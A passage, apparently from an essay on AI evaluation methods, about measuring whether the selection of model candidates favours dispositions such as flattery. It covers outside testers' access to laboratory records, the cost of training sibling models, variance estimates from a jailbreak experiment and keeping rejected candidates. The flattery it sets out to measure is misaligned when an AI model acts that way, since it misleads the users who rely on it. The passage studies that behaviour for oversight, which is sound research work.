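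The last comparison is the most promising for outsiders, because it measures selection directly. A tester could take a base model with hundreds of fine-tunes, score them for flattery, and check whether the more flattering ones had more descendants. The sample would have to include models that nobody copied. The tester would also have to allow for each model's age, general ability and the fame of its developer, since people may copy a well-known company's model whatever its dispositions. A positive result would be evidence only about people who modify open models, who may want different things from the users of a commercial chatbot.

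For commercial models, a laboratory could let an outside tester see its records without publishing them. METR's work at Anthropic is a partial precedent. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 relied on access to the model and some information from the company. A separate assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research used much more internal information. Anthropic could review and edit the evaluation summary before METR approved the final version. A tester looking for selection would need similar access, and should agree on the probes and the analysis before seeing any results.

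### The cost of siblings at full scale

Training siblings of the largest models would be expensive. Meta reported that pretraining its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million processor-hours in 2024. At $2 an hour, one more run would cost about $62 million, and the 200 siblings needed for the design with 81% power would cost about $12 billion. At the same hourly price, 200 siblings of a seven-billion-parameter model that takes 15,000 processor-hours to train would cost about $6 million, a tenth of the cost of one large run.

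A laboratory could avoid most of this work by repeating only the later stages of training from one pretrained model. That is the right comparison if successive releases share the pretrained model, but if each release starts from new weights, it misses much of the variation due to luck. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, repeating only the safety training would have captured about 37% of the variance due to luck. At that proportion, a true standard deviation of 2 points would be estimated as about 1.2, and a tester who used the smaller figure would report selection too often.

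Smaller models trained with the same recipe are another substitute, but small siblings may vary more or less than full-sized ones. The laboratory could train siblings at several small sizes, use the trend to predict the variation at full size, and check the prediction with one extra full-sized run. If the predicted standard deviation is 2 points, two full-sized siblings should differ by more than 5.5 points only 5% of the time. One such pair would reveal only a large error in the prediction.

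Keeping the candidates a laboratory has already trained would be much cheaper. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, so ten rejected candidates would fit on one large hard disk. Protecting them from theft would cost more than storing them. They can't fully replace sibling runs, because developers often change the recipe between candidates on purpose. But they are the models the developers chose between, and once the laboratory deletes them, nobody can measure what that choice selected for.
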